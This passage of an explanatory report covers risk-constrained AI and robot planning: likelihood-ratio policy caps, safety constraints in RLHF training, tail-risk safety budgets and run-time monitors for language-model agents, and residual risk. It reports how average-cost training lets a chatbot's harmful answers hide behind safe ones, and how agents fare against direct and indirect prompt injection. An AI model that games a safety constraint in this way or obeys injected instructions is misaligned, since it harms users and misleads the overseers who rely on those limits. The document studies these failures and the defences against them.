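| 1.25 | 44%, 42%, 14% | 1.69 | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 40%, 45%, 15% | 1.75 | 5.3% |
| No cap | 20%, 30%, 50% | 2.30 | 12.2% |

The search stops at 1.5 and keeps the cap at 1.25. The robot earns 36% more reward than it does under the reference policy. Without the imaginary trip, the estimated violation rate is 4.7%, so the higher reward comes with about 27 more violations per thousand trips.

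The robot can follow the capped policy without retraining by using rejection sampling. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability β divided by the likelihood ratio, or always if the ratio is below β. With β = 1.25, it accepts every careful proposal, 62.5% of the brisk ones and 12.5% of the fast ones. It draws again after each rejection. Here it accepts 45% of proposals overall, so it needs about 2.2 draws per trip. Rejected proposals use only computing time because the robot never carries them out. When the cap is low, it is usually more efficient to draw from the reference policy and filter its proposals.

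Rejection sampling is useful in language models and molecule design, where there are far too many possible outputs to list and rescale. It also lets a designer use a policy that a fresh test would reject outright, because the cap can lower the policy's risk to the limit. If the operator later changes the limit, only the cap has to change.

### Active learning and molecule design

Prinster and colleagues tested policy control on active learning, where a program chooses which examples to learn from next. They used three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and the use of medical care. The program preferred examples it was unsure about, and many of these were "infeasible" under a rule the researchers invented for the test. The method kept infeasible choices within a 20% limit while prediction error fell. In some cases the error was lower than without any limit. However, the researchers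 had given infeasible examples slightly noisier labels, so avoiding them had a built-in benefit.

A harder test imitated biomolecular design. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and a synthetic scoring function rewarded those that contained certain patterns. Sequences with forbidden pairs of neighbouring symbols were infeasible and received no useful score, much as a laboratory learns little about a protein that cells can't produce. The reference policy had learned from about 100,000 sequences from a simpler search program. The model then trained for 20 more rounds on comparisons between better and worse sequences.

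Without a limit, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. Policy control kept that share within the chosen limit, and scores still improved. With moderate limits, above 60%, the controlled models did slightly better than the uncontrolled one. Prinster and colleagues suggest this is because they wasted fewer evaluations on infeasible proposals.

This result shows that a safety limit doesn't always reduce performance, but its effect depends on the consequences of a violation. Testing an infeasible sequence wastes a test and provides little information for the model, so avoiding some of these sequences directly helps the search. A robot, however, may finish its task sooner by driving too close to a shelf. A 60% limit would be far too loose for most physical hazards, and the experiment doesn't suggest that a strict limit would improve the search.

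In a fourth test, a program searched for the highest point of a mathematical function with a 40% limit on infeasible tries. At three settings of the program, violations stayed well below the limit with policy control but exceeded it without. Rewards were similar or slightly better with policy control, even though it left some of the allowance unused.

### What the guarantee assumes

The reference policy must satisfy the limit and have some chance of taking any action the new policy might take. If the robot had never gone fast, its records would contain no evidence about fast trips. The agent must also be able to calculate the probability of its actions under both policies. Many language models can do this for the text they generate, but the probabilities may be hard to obtain for an agent that chooses its actions by search.

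The environment has to be stationary, meaning the agent keeps meeting the same mix of situations and its actions keep having the same effects. If the warehouse becomes more crowded, the risk will be higher than in the old records, and the designer has to recalibrate the cap.

The loss needs a known maximum because the estimate includes an imaginary trip with that loss. In the robot example, the maximum is 1, and the imaginary trip adds about 0.003 to an estimate that must stay below 0.05. If the worst accident counted 100 times as much as an ordinary violation, the trip would add about 0.28, and the designer would need many more records before any policy could pass.

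Even when these conditions hold, the limit may be slightly exceeded. Prinster and colleagues prove that

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

where ε is the average relative change in the cap when one record is replaced. With a 5% limit, a maximum loss of 1 and ε = 1%, the bound is 5.95%. Replacing most of the robot's records would leave the cap at 1.25, but turning one violation on a fast trip into a safe trip would raise it to 1.5. The proof also requires exact weights. When the records come from several earlier policies, calculating these means adding up every possible order of the data, so the researchers use an approximation that the proof doesn't cover.

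The guarantee also holds only on average over the records the designer might have collected. If half of all designers ended up with policies at 2% risk and half at 8%, the average would still be 5%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by estimating how far the method might understate the risk of any candidate and adding that amount to every risk estimate. The chosen policy then satisfies the limit with high probability, though the paper proves this only as the amount of data grows without bound.

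In the warehouse, the estimate of 4.7% for the robot's capped policy has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate could easily be above the 5% limit. A 95% upper bound would be about 6.5%. Of the caps in the table, only 0.25 and 0.5 give upper bounds below the limit, so a designer who wanted high confidence that the particular policy chosen meets the limit would have to accept a reward of 1.42 instead of 1.69.

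## Shared safety budgets in language models and their agents

Safety limits for language models often apply to an average over all the questions people ask. A chatbot that is very cautious with most users has spare margin under its limit, and training can use that margin by teaching the chatbot to give other users answers that are more helpful but harmful. Agents that use software tools raise a related problem, because all the steps of a task may share one safety budget.

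### A limit on average harm

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Choosing between answers to a dangerous question is hard because the more helpful answer may also be the more harmful one. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The annotators also labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where safe meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm.

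The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model C, which should give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. Ideally, the language model would maximise its average reward subject to

C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every answer y

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average:

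E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

The designer chooses the number d, and a larger d pushes the average cost further below zero. Lagrangian training enforced this limit. After three rounds of this training, human evaluators found Alpaca-7B, a small open model, both more helpful and less harmful than before.

Dai and colleagues intended the parameter d to control the probability of harmful answers, but a limit on the average cost can't do this reliably, because low-cost answers offset high-cost ones.

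### When safe answers pay for unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". In their example, a model answers two prompts with safety costs of −10 and +5. The second answer is unsafe, but the average of −2.5 still satisfies a limit of zero because the spare margin on the first prompt offsets the harm on the second.

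Compensation can also make safe answers worse. Suppose the two costs start at −2 and +5, for an average of 1.5. Training could meet the limit by making the first user's answer needlessly evasive while leaving the second user's answer harmful.

Peng and colleagues' method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), counts only positive costs. It replaces C with max(C, 0), so an answer far below the limit earns no credit:

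| Costs of the two answers | Average cost | Average positive cost | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and +5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| −10 and +5 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| −1 and −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average positive cost is zero only if no answer exceeds the limit, so requiring it to be zero restores the original rule that every answer must stay within the limit. During training, RePO sorts each batch of answers into safe and unsafe ones. It trains the model only for helpfulness on the safe answers and adds a penalty with weight λ on the unsafe ones. Unlike the multiplier in Lagrangian training, this λ can only rise, up to a cap, so a run of safe answers never reduces the penalty weight.

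To test for compensation, Peng and colleagues chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make the model safer, because the model already met that limit. RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. In additional tests with five random seeds, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe at the end of Safe RLHF training, compared with only a few under RePO.

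The main comparison used new prompts. The cost model from training scored one set of answers. GPT-4o judged another set, most of which were answers to a separate collection of harmful or controversial requests.

| Model | Training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Original | 6.2 | 44% | 24% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% |
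| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.9 | 96% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 7.5 | 42% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 77% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.4 | 91% | 69% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was almost seven units below the limit, yet 23% of its answers were unsafe. RePO reduced this to 9% and scored slightly higher than the original model for helpfulness, while Safe RLHF scored lower. However, GPT-4o judged about 30% of the RePO model's answers unsafe.

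Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to counting only positive costs, but other differences may have contributed. For Llama, they trained RePO with a learning rate 2.5 times as high as Safe RLHF's. For Alpaca, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that others had trained and released.

### A more certain average

A model can also appear to meet an average limit because of luck in the training data. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this in two stages. They first train under a stricter limit,

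average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ τ

where τ is the real limit and K depends on the amount of data and the desired confidence. They then test the model on prompts held back from training and calculate an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may keep the old model. If the test's statistical assumptions hold, the probability of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is at most a level the designer chooses, such as 10%.

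The result is a more reliable average, but it is still an average. Suppose half of a model's answers cost −10 and half cost +5, so the standard deviation is 7.5. With 4,000 test prompts and a limit of zero, the 90% upper bound is

−2.5 + 1.28 × 7.5/√4,000 ≈ −2.35

The model passes easily, although half its answers are unsafe. The stricter training limit discourages such wide variation, but neither stage counts the unsafe answers.

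In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model that exceeded its limit. This barely supports the claim, since 30 trials without a failure put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 9.5%. In another experiment, Chittepu and colleagues trained one model per method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while the high-confidence method met all five. The guarantee assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same after release, so users who reword harmful requests to avoid detection could invalidate it.

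The limit is also harder to interpret than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF also uses. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged, so a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe answers.

### Fixed penalties, cost distributions and choosing among answers

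A fixed penalty avoids the swings of an adjustable one. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

with a constant λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 10, then λ = 100 is enough to keep the best policy within 0.1 of the limit, because any larger excess would cost more than the whole range of rewards. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ chosen by experiment.

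This formula looks like RePO's, but it averages the costs before removing the negative part. For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, the excess is zero, whereas RePO's formula gives 2.5. A low-cost answer can therefore still offset one that exceeds the limit. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their method enforces safety on average, and argue that a worst-case limit on every answer would make training brittle.

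They also find faults in Safe RLHF's cost model. Five answers to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and give a harmless answer a positive cost because the others are even safer. The model also reacts to keywords. It rated one refusal unsafe, apparently because the refusal described social engineering as dangerous and unethical. Errors like these matter more when a method penalises individual answers, because other scores can't offset a false alarm. Pandit and colleagues instead train a classifier on safe and unsafe labels, and it agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time.

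Another approach compares a model's whole cost distribution with a reference model's. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. If each model's answers are ranked from lowest to highest cost, the new model satisfies the condition when its cost is no higher than the reference model's at any rank. A very safe answer then can't make up for a worse one elsewhere in the ranking.

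The condition is hard to train on directly, so the method uses a substitute:

average over all ranks of max(0, reference cost − new cost) ≥ κ

where κ is the required improvement. Ranks where the new model is worse count as zero, so they don't reduce the total. If the reference model's costs are −2 and +4 and the new model's are −10 and +5, the improvements are 8 and 0, for an average of 4. The new model passes with κ = 4 even though its worst answer is more harmful than before. Designers can reduce this problem by giving more weight to the most harmful ranks. With all the weight on the worse answer, the new model would fail. In the experiments, the method produced less harmful answers than Safe RLHF with comparable helpfulness, and it also did better on harmful requests from outside the training data.

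A developer can also control harm without retraining the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method that generates several answers to each prompt and chooses the one with the highest R − λC, where R is the answer's reward, C is its cost in harm, and λ is the weight given to that cost. Raising λ never raises the average cost of the theoretically best policy, so a simple search on a small set of prompts finds the λ that meets the limit on average cost. If one answer has a reward of 8 and a cost of 3, and another has a reward of 5 and a cost of −2, the method chooses the second whenever λ is above 0.6.

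When the limit changes, the developer only has to recalculate λ. But λ is the same for every prompt, so a harmful answer can still be chosen if its reward is high enough. λ corresponds to the average limit only when the program chooses among complete answers. If the program uses the score to pick each word or word fragment, λ is a rule of thumb. In the tests, choosing among complete answers gave the best results and came close to methods that retrain the model.

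### A budget for an agent's whole task

A language-model agent may read files, search the web and send messages in one task. Checking each step separately can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, November 2026) gives the whole task a single safety budget. Its method, TAS, assigns each step a cost based on what the tool does, what data it handles and a second language model's judgement of the risk, then subtracts that cost from the budget.

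Before each step, TAS samples 200 possible versions of it and estimates the tail risk, a weighted average over the costliest 5%. Higher costs get slightly more weight, but the weights differ by only about 5%, so the result is almost the same as the 5% CVaR. It then applies one of three rules:

- If the tail risk is below the remaining budget, the agent takes the step.
- If it equals the remaining budget, the agent takes the step and then stops.
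- If it is above the remaining budget, TAS rejects the step and has the agent try a different action. After several failed attempts, such as three, the agent gives a safe standard reply and ends the task.

Suppose an agent has used 12 units of a 20-unit budget and is about to email a report. In 189 of the 200 samples the step uses 1 unit, but in the other 11 the email includes customer records and the step uses 9. TAS rejects the step because its tail risk is 9 units, more than the 8 left, even though the average is 1.44.

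A shared budget lets the agent take more risk when it needs to, but it has drawbacks. The whole budget is available at the start of the task, so a step with a tail risk of 19 would pass. If each harmless step used 0.5 units, forty of them would use up the budget and end a long but safe task. A single outcome can also be worse than the tail risk, because the tail risk is an average of bad outcomes.

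### Results under attack

Pan and colleagues tested TAS mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker's instructions divert an agent from its task. In a direct attack, the instructions are part of the user's request. In an indirect attack, they are in material the agent reads while working, such as tool output. The table shows results on the Agent Security Bench test without a defence and with TAS.

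| Model | Direct attacks that succeed | Indirect attacks that succeed | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 87.75% → 43.50% | 45.50% → 13.95% | 55.50% → 58.25% |
| Qwen2-72B | 94.50% → 48.35% | 23.75% → 17.05% | 19.75% → 22.00% |
| GPT-4o | 55.50% → 40.35% | 62.00% → 45.65% | 80.00% → 79.50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.80% → 48.40% | 63.15% → 42.25% | 92.00% → 94.75% |

TAS reduced the success of both kinds of attack on every model with almost no loss of ordinary performance. Both the tail risk and the budget contributed. When Pan and colleagues used the average cost instead of the tail risk, direct attacks on Llama3-70B succeeded 69.75% of the time. Without the budget check, the rate returned to 87.75%. The advantage over simpler defences was smaller on the newest model, GPT-5.2, where a defence that only adds an instruction to the prompt reduced the success rate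 of direct attacks to 53.85%, compared with 48.40% for TAS.

Agents could stay within the scored budget and still fail often. Direct attacks succeeded at least 40% of the time on every model. Since TAS blocks steps predicted to exceed the budget, most of these attacks must have involved actions that scored low enough to pass. Results also varied widely between tests. On another benchmark, AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded only 1.36% of the time with TAS, but the rate without it was already low, at 6.78%.

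Pan and colleagues also introduced random errors into 10% of the risk scores. Average attack success barely changed, rising from 45.15% to 45.61%, while task completion fell from 63.63% to 59.37%. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 samples. But an attacker would look for harmful actions that consistently receive low scores, which this test doesn't cover.

The paper reports a false-alarm rate of 36.68% for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, but this figure is the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, which is 43.26% for an agent with no defence. It is therefore unclear how often TAS blocks harmless steps. TAS requires 2.34 times as much computation as an undefended agent.

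Of the tested models, Llama 3, Qwen2 and GPT-4o date from 2024, and GPT-5.2 is about a year old. Newer models may resist these attacks better, but they can also do more with the tools they control, so the table is a poor guide to how current agents would perform.

### Predicting trouble several steps ahead

TAS keeps track of past costs but estimates the risk of only the next step. An agent may take a harmless-looking step that makes a later accident likely. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability that the agent will stay safe for the rest of its task.

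ProbGuard first reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often each situation led to each other one in recorded runs. If p(s) is the probability of staying safe from situation s, then

p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × p(s′)

where P(s′ | s) is the estimated probability that s′ comes next. The value of p is 0 in an unsafe situation and 1 after a safe finish.

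Suppose a robot is cooking in the kitchen. It finishes safely 90% of the time and leaves the room with the stove on 10% of the time. Once outside, it returns 60% of the time and otherwise causes an accident. These probabilities give a 96% chance of staying safe while the robot is in the kitchen and 57% once it has left. With a threshold of 90%, ProbGuard would intervene as soon as the robot left, before any accident.

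Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that used GPT-4o mini. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so that the agent could change its plan.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop when the chance of staying safe is below 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
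| Stop below 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented most unsafe runs, but the agent completed only about one task in ten. Warning it at the same threshold preserved 80% of the original completions and prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs. This warning was safer and more productive than stopping the agent at the 50% threshold.

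A threshold that works in one setting may not work in another. In a driving simulator, ProbGuard raised no false alarms at a threshold of 30%, but its false-alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 50% and 100% at a threshold of 70%. The estimates are also uncertain because Wang and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs for each task or driving scenario. They calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 to 1,016 runs. More runs would not correct a poor choice of which facts to record. If the probability of an accident depends on how long the stove has been on and ProbGuard doesn't record that time, it will give the same estimate after one minute as after an hour.

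## The risk that remains and how much margin to keep

Every method described so far relies on an estimate of whether the agent will stay within its limit. Residual risk is the chance and severity of harm that remain even when a plan is estimated to meet its constraint. It includes the failures that the limit allows and any that the estimate misses. Both tend to grow as the agent uses more of its margin.

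In the ten-step mission, using the full 5% limit raises the expected failures in 1,000 missions from about 10 to 50, provided that fast steps fail 1% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, the plan with four fast steps has a risk of

1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.999⁶ = 8.3%

instead of 4.5%. The table gives the expected failures in 1,000 missions for several plans:

| Plan | Reward | Failures if fast steps fail 1% of the time | Failures if they fail 2% of the time |
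|---|---|---|---|
| No fast steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two fast steps | 12 | 28 | 47 |
| Four fast steps | 14 | 45 | 83 |
| Four or five, by coin toss | 14.56 | 50 | 93 |

The error doesn't affect the all-careful plan, but it adds 43 failures to the plan that uses the whole limit. An agent close to its limit therefore has less margin for this error and is more exposed to it.

### Sizing a reserve

A designer who suspects that fast steps could fail 2% of the time can plan for that rate. Three fast steps would then carry a 6.5% risk, so only two fit within the limit, for a reward of 12 and a risk of 4.7%. If the original 1% estimate is right, the actual risk is 2.8%. The remaining 2.2 percentage points are a reserve, which is spare margin that the designer deliberately keeps to cover errors. Keeping this reserve reduces the reward by two units per mission compared with the plan that uses four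 fast steps.

The same procedure works for other plans:

1. Calculate the plan's risk from the best available estimates.
2. Replace each doubtful estimate with the worst value that the evidence can't rule out, and calculate the risk again.
3. Make the plan more careful until this second figure is within the limit.
4. Multiply both risk figures by the number of missions and the harm done by a failure, to see how much harm the plan may still cause.

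Test data can supply the pessimistic value in line 2. Suppose fast steps failed five times in 500 trials. The observed rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 2.1%, which still leaves room for two fast steps. With 50 failures in 5,000 trials, the observed rate is the same, but the upper bound falls to about 1.3%, and a third fast step fits. More testing can therefore let the agent use part of the reserve to earn more reward under the same limit.

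Setting every doubtful estimate to its worst value is very cautious if the errors are independent, because they are unlikely to all be bad at the same time. It is more reasonable when one mistake affects all the estimates. Here, a single number determines the risk of every fast step, so errors can't cancel out between steps. For mistakes that no trial would reveal, such as a hazard missing from the model, the designer can only use judgement to decide how much margin to keep.

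### Why optimisers favour underestimated risks

The optimizer's curse, which affects selection among tested candidates, also occurs inside a planner before any test. A plan whose risk the planner underestimates is more likely to pass and has more room to earn reward. The bias can occur with only one candidate. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes a systematic overvaluation that occurs when someone chooses an uncertain option because its estimate passes a threshold. Accepting a plan because its estimated risk is below a limit has the same effect.

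Learning agents can repeat the error at every update, because an agent that is trying to reduce its cost picks the action with the lowest estimate, then uses that estimate to judge the actions that lead to it. Suppose three actions each have a true future cost of 10, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the three is 8.3 on average. With 20 actions, the lowest is 6.3 on average.

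*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tests for this bias in two standard training methods, CPO and a version of Lagrangian training. It compares the agents' cost estimates with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training, so dangerous actions with high rewards looked safe.

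Their remedy, MICE, stores a record of unsafe situations and adds an extra cost when the agent is in a similar one, adjusting that cost to avoid overcorrecting. On eight simulated tasks, with six training runs each, MICE reduced violations while matching or exceeding the rewards of other methods. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a fixed amount, rewards fell, and adding 5 units led to more violations than adding 3. A reserve may therefore work better when it targets situations where the agent is likely to be wrong.

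*Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) trains several cost estimators and uses an upper bound based on all of them, which leaves fewer policies to choose from. It also explains why cost errors matter more than reward errors. Reward estimates only need to rank actions correctly, but an agent compares cost estimates with a fixed limit, so their size must be accurate too.

### Measuring the curse

Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, tested selection rules in simulations where they could calculate the right answer. In one test, a rule had to choose among 21 strategies for treating sepsis patients, with a limit on the number of treatments per patient. They calculated each strategy's true survival rate and number of treatments per patient, then added random errors of 15% to produce the estimates.

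A simple rule chose the strategy with the highest estimated survival rate among those whose estimated average number of treatments was within the budget. With a budget of four treatments, the chosen strategy's true average was over the budget in 18.7% of cases. Across all budgets, this happened in 8.0% of cases with 21 candidate strategies and 4.6% with seven.

Much of the problem came from choosing strategies close to the budget, where even a tiny error can put a choice over it. With no added error, sampling variation alone put 12.8% of choices over budget. Adding errors to the cost estimates raised this only to 14.0%. Adding errors to the survival estimates lowered it to 6.3%, because the rule then chose strategies close to the budget less often.

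Another rule allowed at most a 20% chance that a patient's treatments would exceed the budget. It never chose a strategy with an average cost over the budget, even with random errors of 30%. It kept average costs well below the budget, which also protected it when Kim and Jang made all the cost estimates too low:

| Underestimate of cost | Choices with a true average cost over the budget |
|---|---|
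| 10% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 9.2% |
| 50% | 33.1% |

The reserve worked up to a certain level of error and failed quickly beyond it. Even 30% is not a safe general allowance, because one trained predictor caused violations although its average error was within the tolerable range. The reserve also reduced survival. At 15% error, survival was 9 to 27 percentage points lower than with the best strategy that had an acceptable average cost, although part of this loss came from using a stricter constraint.

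Kim and Jang also provide a formula for the reserve needed when the designer estimates the chance of exceeding the budget from a limited number of runs. With M candidates, n independent runs for each, and a permitted probability η that the guarantee fails, the reserve is

δ = √(ln(2M/η)/(2n))

In the simulations, the true chance of exceeding the budget was above the permitted level for up to 47.9% of choices, but it was more than δ above that level for at most 0.4%. However, the formula is too cautious for small limits. With 20 candidates, 1,000 runs each and η = 5%, the reserve is 5.8 percentage points, which is larger than a 5% limit. Choosing one policy and testing it on fresh runs is usually more practical.

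Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper on the optimizer's curse, confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. The curse is worse for a planner that fine-tunes a path, because the planner compares a huge number of nearly identical plans.

### Why flexible plans need more evidence

A planner can also test its plan on N randomly sampled scenarios and require it to be safe in all of them. If the plan has d adjustable numbers, the optimiser can fit it closely to those particular scenarios. For convex problems with a single best solution, *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) proves that the plan's true failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − β if

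Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to d − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The left side is also the probability that a fixed plan with failure rate ε fails in fewer than d of N trials. An optimised plan that passes every scenario therefore gets the same guarantee as a fixed plan that failed d − 1 times.

For a 5% limit and 95% confidence, a plan with one adjustable number needs 59 scenarios, and a plan with ten needs 311. With only 59 scenarios, the guarantee for the ten-number plan would weaken from 5% to about 25%. *Reduced Sample Complexity in Scenario-Based Control System Design via Constraint Scaling* (2024) gives a simpler, more cautious rule that adds 2/ε scenarios for each adjustable number, or 40 at a 5% limit and 200 at a 1% limit.

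More data doesn't help if the model is wrong in the situations that the optimised plan creates. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example of a model that is accurate and calibrated on past data from randomly assigned treatments, but makes much larger errors for the treatment the optimiser chooses. In one version, the model predicts three-quarters of the best achievable outcome, but the real outcome is zero. Splitting the past data into separate sets for choosing and checking doesn't prevent this, so the designer needs results from the new plan itself.

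### Changed conditions

Conditions can also change for reasons unrelated to the plan. Suppose fast steps fail 1% of the time in clear water, where the designer tested them, but 6% of the time in murky water. If one mission in five takes place in murky water, the average rate is 2%. The plan with four fast steps then fails in 8.1% of missions overall and in 22% of murky-water missions.

A reserve that covers the average would limit every mission to two fast steps. If the agent can recognise murky water before a mission starts, it can instead take four fast steps in clear water and none in murky water. Assuming careful steps are equally safe in both, this lowers the overall risk from 4.7% to 3.8% and raises the average reward from 12 to 13.2.

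### Failures across a fleet

A limit for each vehicle doesn't determine the risk to a fleet. Suppose an operator runs 20 vehicles, each with a 5% chance of loss. The expected loss is one vehicle whether the failures are independent or all have the same cause, but the possible outcomes are very different:

| Outcome | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one loss | 64% | 5% |
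| Five or more losses | 0.3% | 5% |
| All 20 vehicles lost | practically 0% | 5% |

A faulty map or software update could cause the second pattern, and separate risk figures for each vehicle wouldn't reveal it. Kim and Jang prove a similar result for the stages of a plan. If two stages each use a unit of resources in half of all runs, both use one in 25% of runs when the stages are independent, but in 50% when the same random event controls them.

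An error in the estimated failure rate affects every mission, so it can be a shared cause of failure. Suppose the designer thinks that fast steps are equally likely to have a 1% or a 2% failure rate. The four-step plan will then cause about 45 or about 83 failures in 1,000 missions, not the average of 64. Running more missions doesn't reduce this uncertainty unless the designer learns from them and changes the plan.

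An operator who wants at most a 5% chance of losing any of the 20 vehicles must keep each vehicle's chance of loss to about 0.26%, if failures are independent. Even the all-careful plan, at 1.0%, exceeds that. The operator may also want a separate limit on large losses. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* proposes treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year.

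### Severity that a probability limit ignores

A chance constraint counts every failure equally, although a fast collision usually does more damage than a slow one. Suppose a failure does as much harm as losing 50 units of reward on a careful step and 150 on a fast step. If the agent takes its four fast steps first, expected harm rises about 12-fold, from 0.5 units under the all-careful plan to 6.2, while the failure probability rises only 4.5-fold. The extra 5.7 units of harm exceed the four extra units of reward.

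Kim and Jang recommend a chance constraint when the harm hardly depends on the size of a violation, and a limit on CVaR, the average of the worst outcomes, when larger violations do more harm. The designer can't keep the same percentage when switching between them. In their four simulations, the actual violation probability was at most 31% of the nominal tolerance under the CVaR rule, but reached 75% to 91% of it under the chance constraint at its loosest settings. At the same actual violation probability, the two rules performed almost equally well in three of the simulations. In the fourth, CVaR did better by 4.9 percentage points, mainly because of a single choice at one budget.

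### Is unused margin waste?

Some margin may remain after the designer has set aside a reserve. One view is that the agent should use it, because the limit already sets how much risk is acceptable. Ono and Williams argue for a limit because it is often hard to put a value on failure, as when comparing the value of a scientific discovery with the loss of an underwater vehicle. Ono and colleagues add that a penalty for failure can't guarantee a bound on its probability. On this view, the operator chooses an acceptable probability of failure and the planner gets the best performance it can within that limit.

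The opposing view is that risk should be reduced further even when it is already within the limit. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires British employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 mine safety case, the Court of Appeal had interpreted that phrase to mean that an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (the acronym stands for "as low as reasonably practicable") gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is not.

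British regulators also use numerical limits, but meeting them isn't enough. HSE's guideline for the highest tolerable risk of death is 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public exposed to a risk in society's wider interest. HSE says "these limits rarely bite", and the actual rate for construction workers in 1999/2000 was about 1 in 21,000. An employer whose workers faced a risk of 1 in 5,000 would be within the limit but would still have to adopt any reasonably practicable measure that lowered the risk.

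The two views partly concern different harms. The British duty protects people's health and safety, so it doesn't require an operator to avoid losing an uncrewed vehicle when no one could get hurt. It doesn't require zero risk either. HSE accepts weaker controls when evidence shows a hazard is significantly less dangerous than previously thought, provided the remaining risk is still as low as reasonably practicable.

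### Comparing the shadow price with the harm

The shadow price is a way to test both views. At the 5% limit in the ten-step mission, it is about 116 units of reward per failure. Earlier fast steps gain slightly less reward per unit of risk, starting at 112 for the first. If a failure is worse than losing about 116 units of reward, no fast step is worth taking, but an agent that treats the limit as a target would still take the four that the limit permits.

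Below about 112 units, every fast step is worth its estimated risk. A rule modelled on British law would still be stricter, because it gives extra weight to safety. HSE sets no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, but suppose it were three to one. The agent could then go fast only if a failure cost less than about 37 units. The table shows how many fast steps each rule allows:

| Cost of one failure | Use the whole limit | Weigh harm against reward | Require gross disproportion of 3 to 1 |
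|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 80 units | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 200 units | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Ono and Williams are right that the harm from a failure can be hard to quantify, but this comparison doesn't need an exact figure. The designer only needs to judge whether a failure is worse than losing 116 units of reward, roughly the reward from eight missions with four fast steps. If losing the vehicle would stop work for 20 missions, the lost reward is at least 200 units, not counting the vehicle itself, so the operator should choose the all-careful plan.

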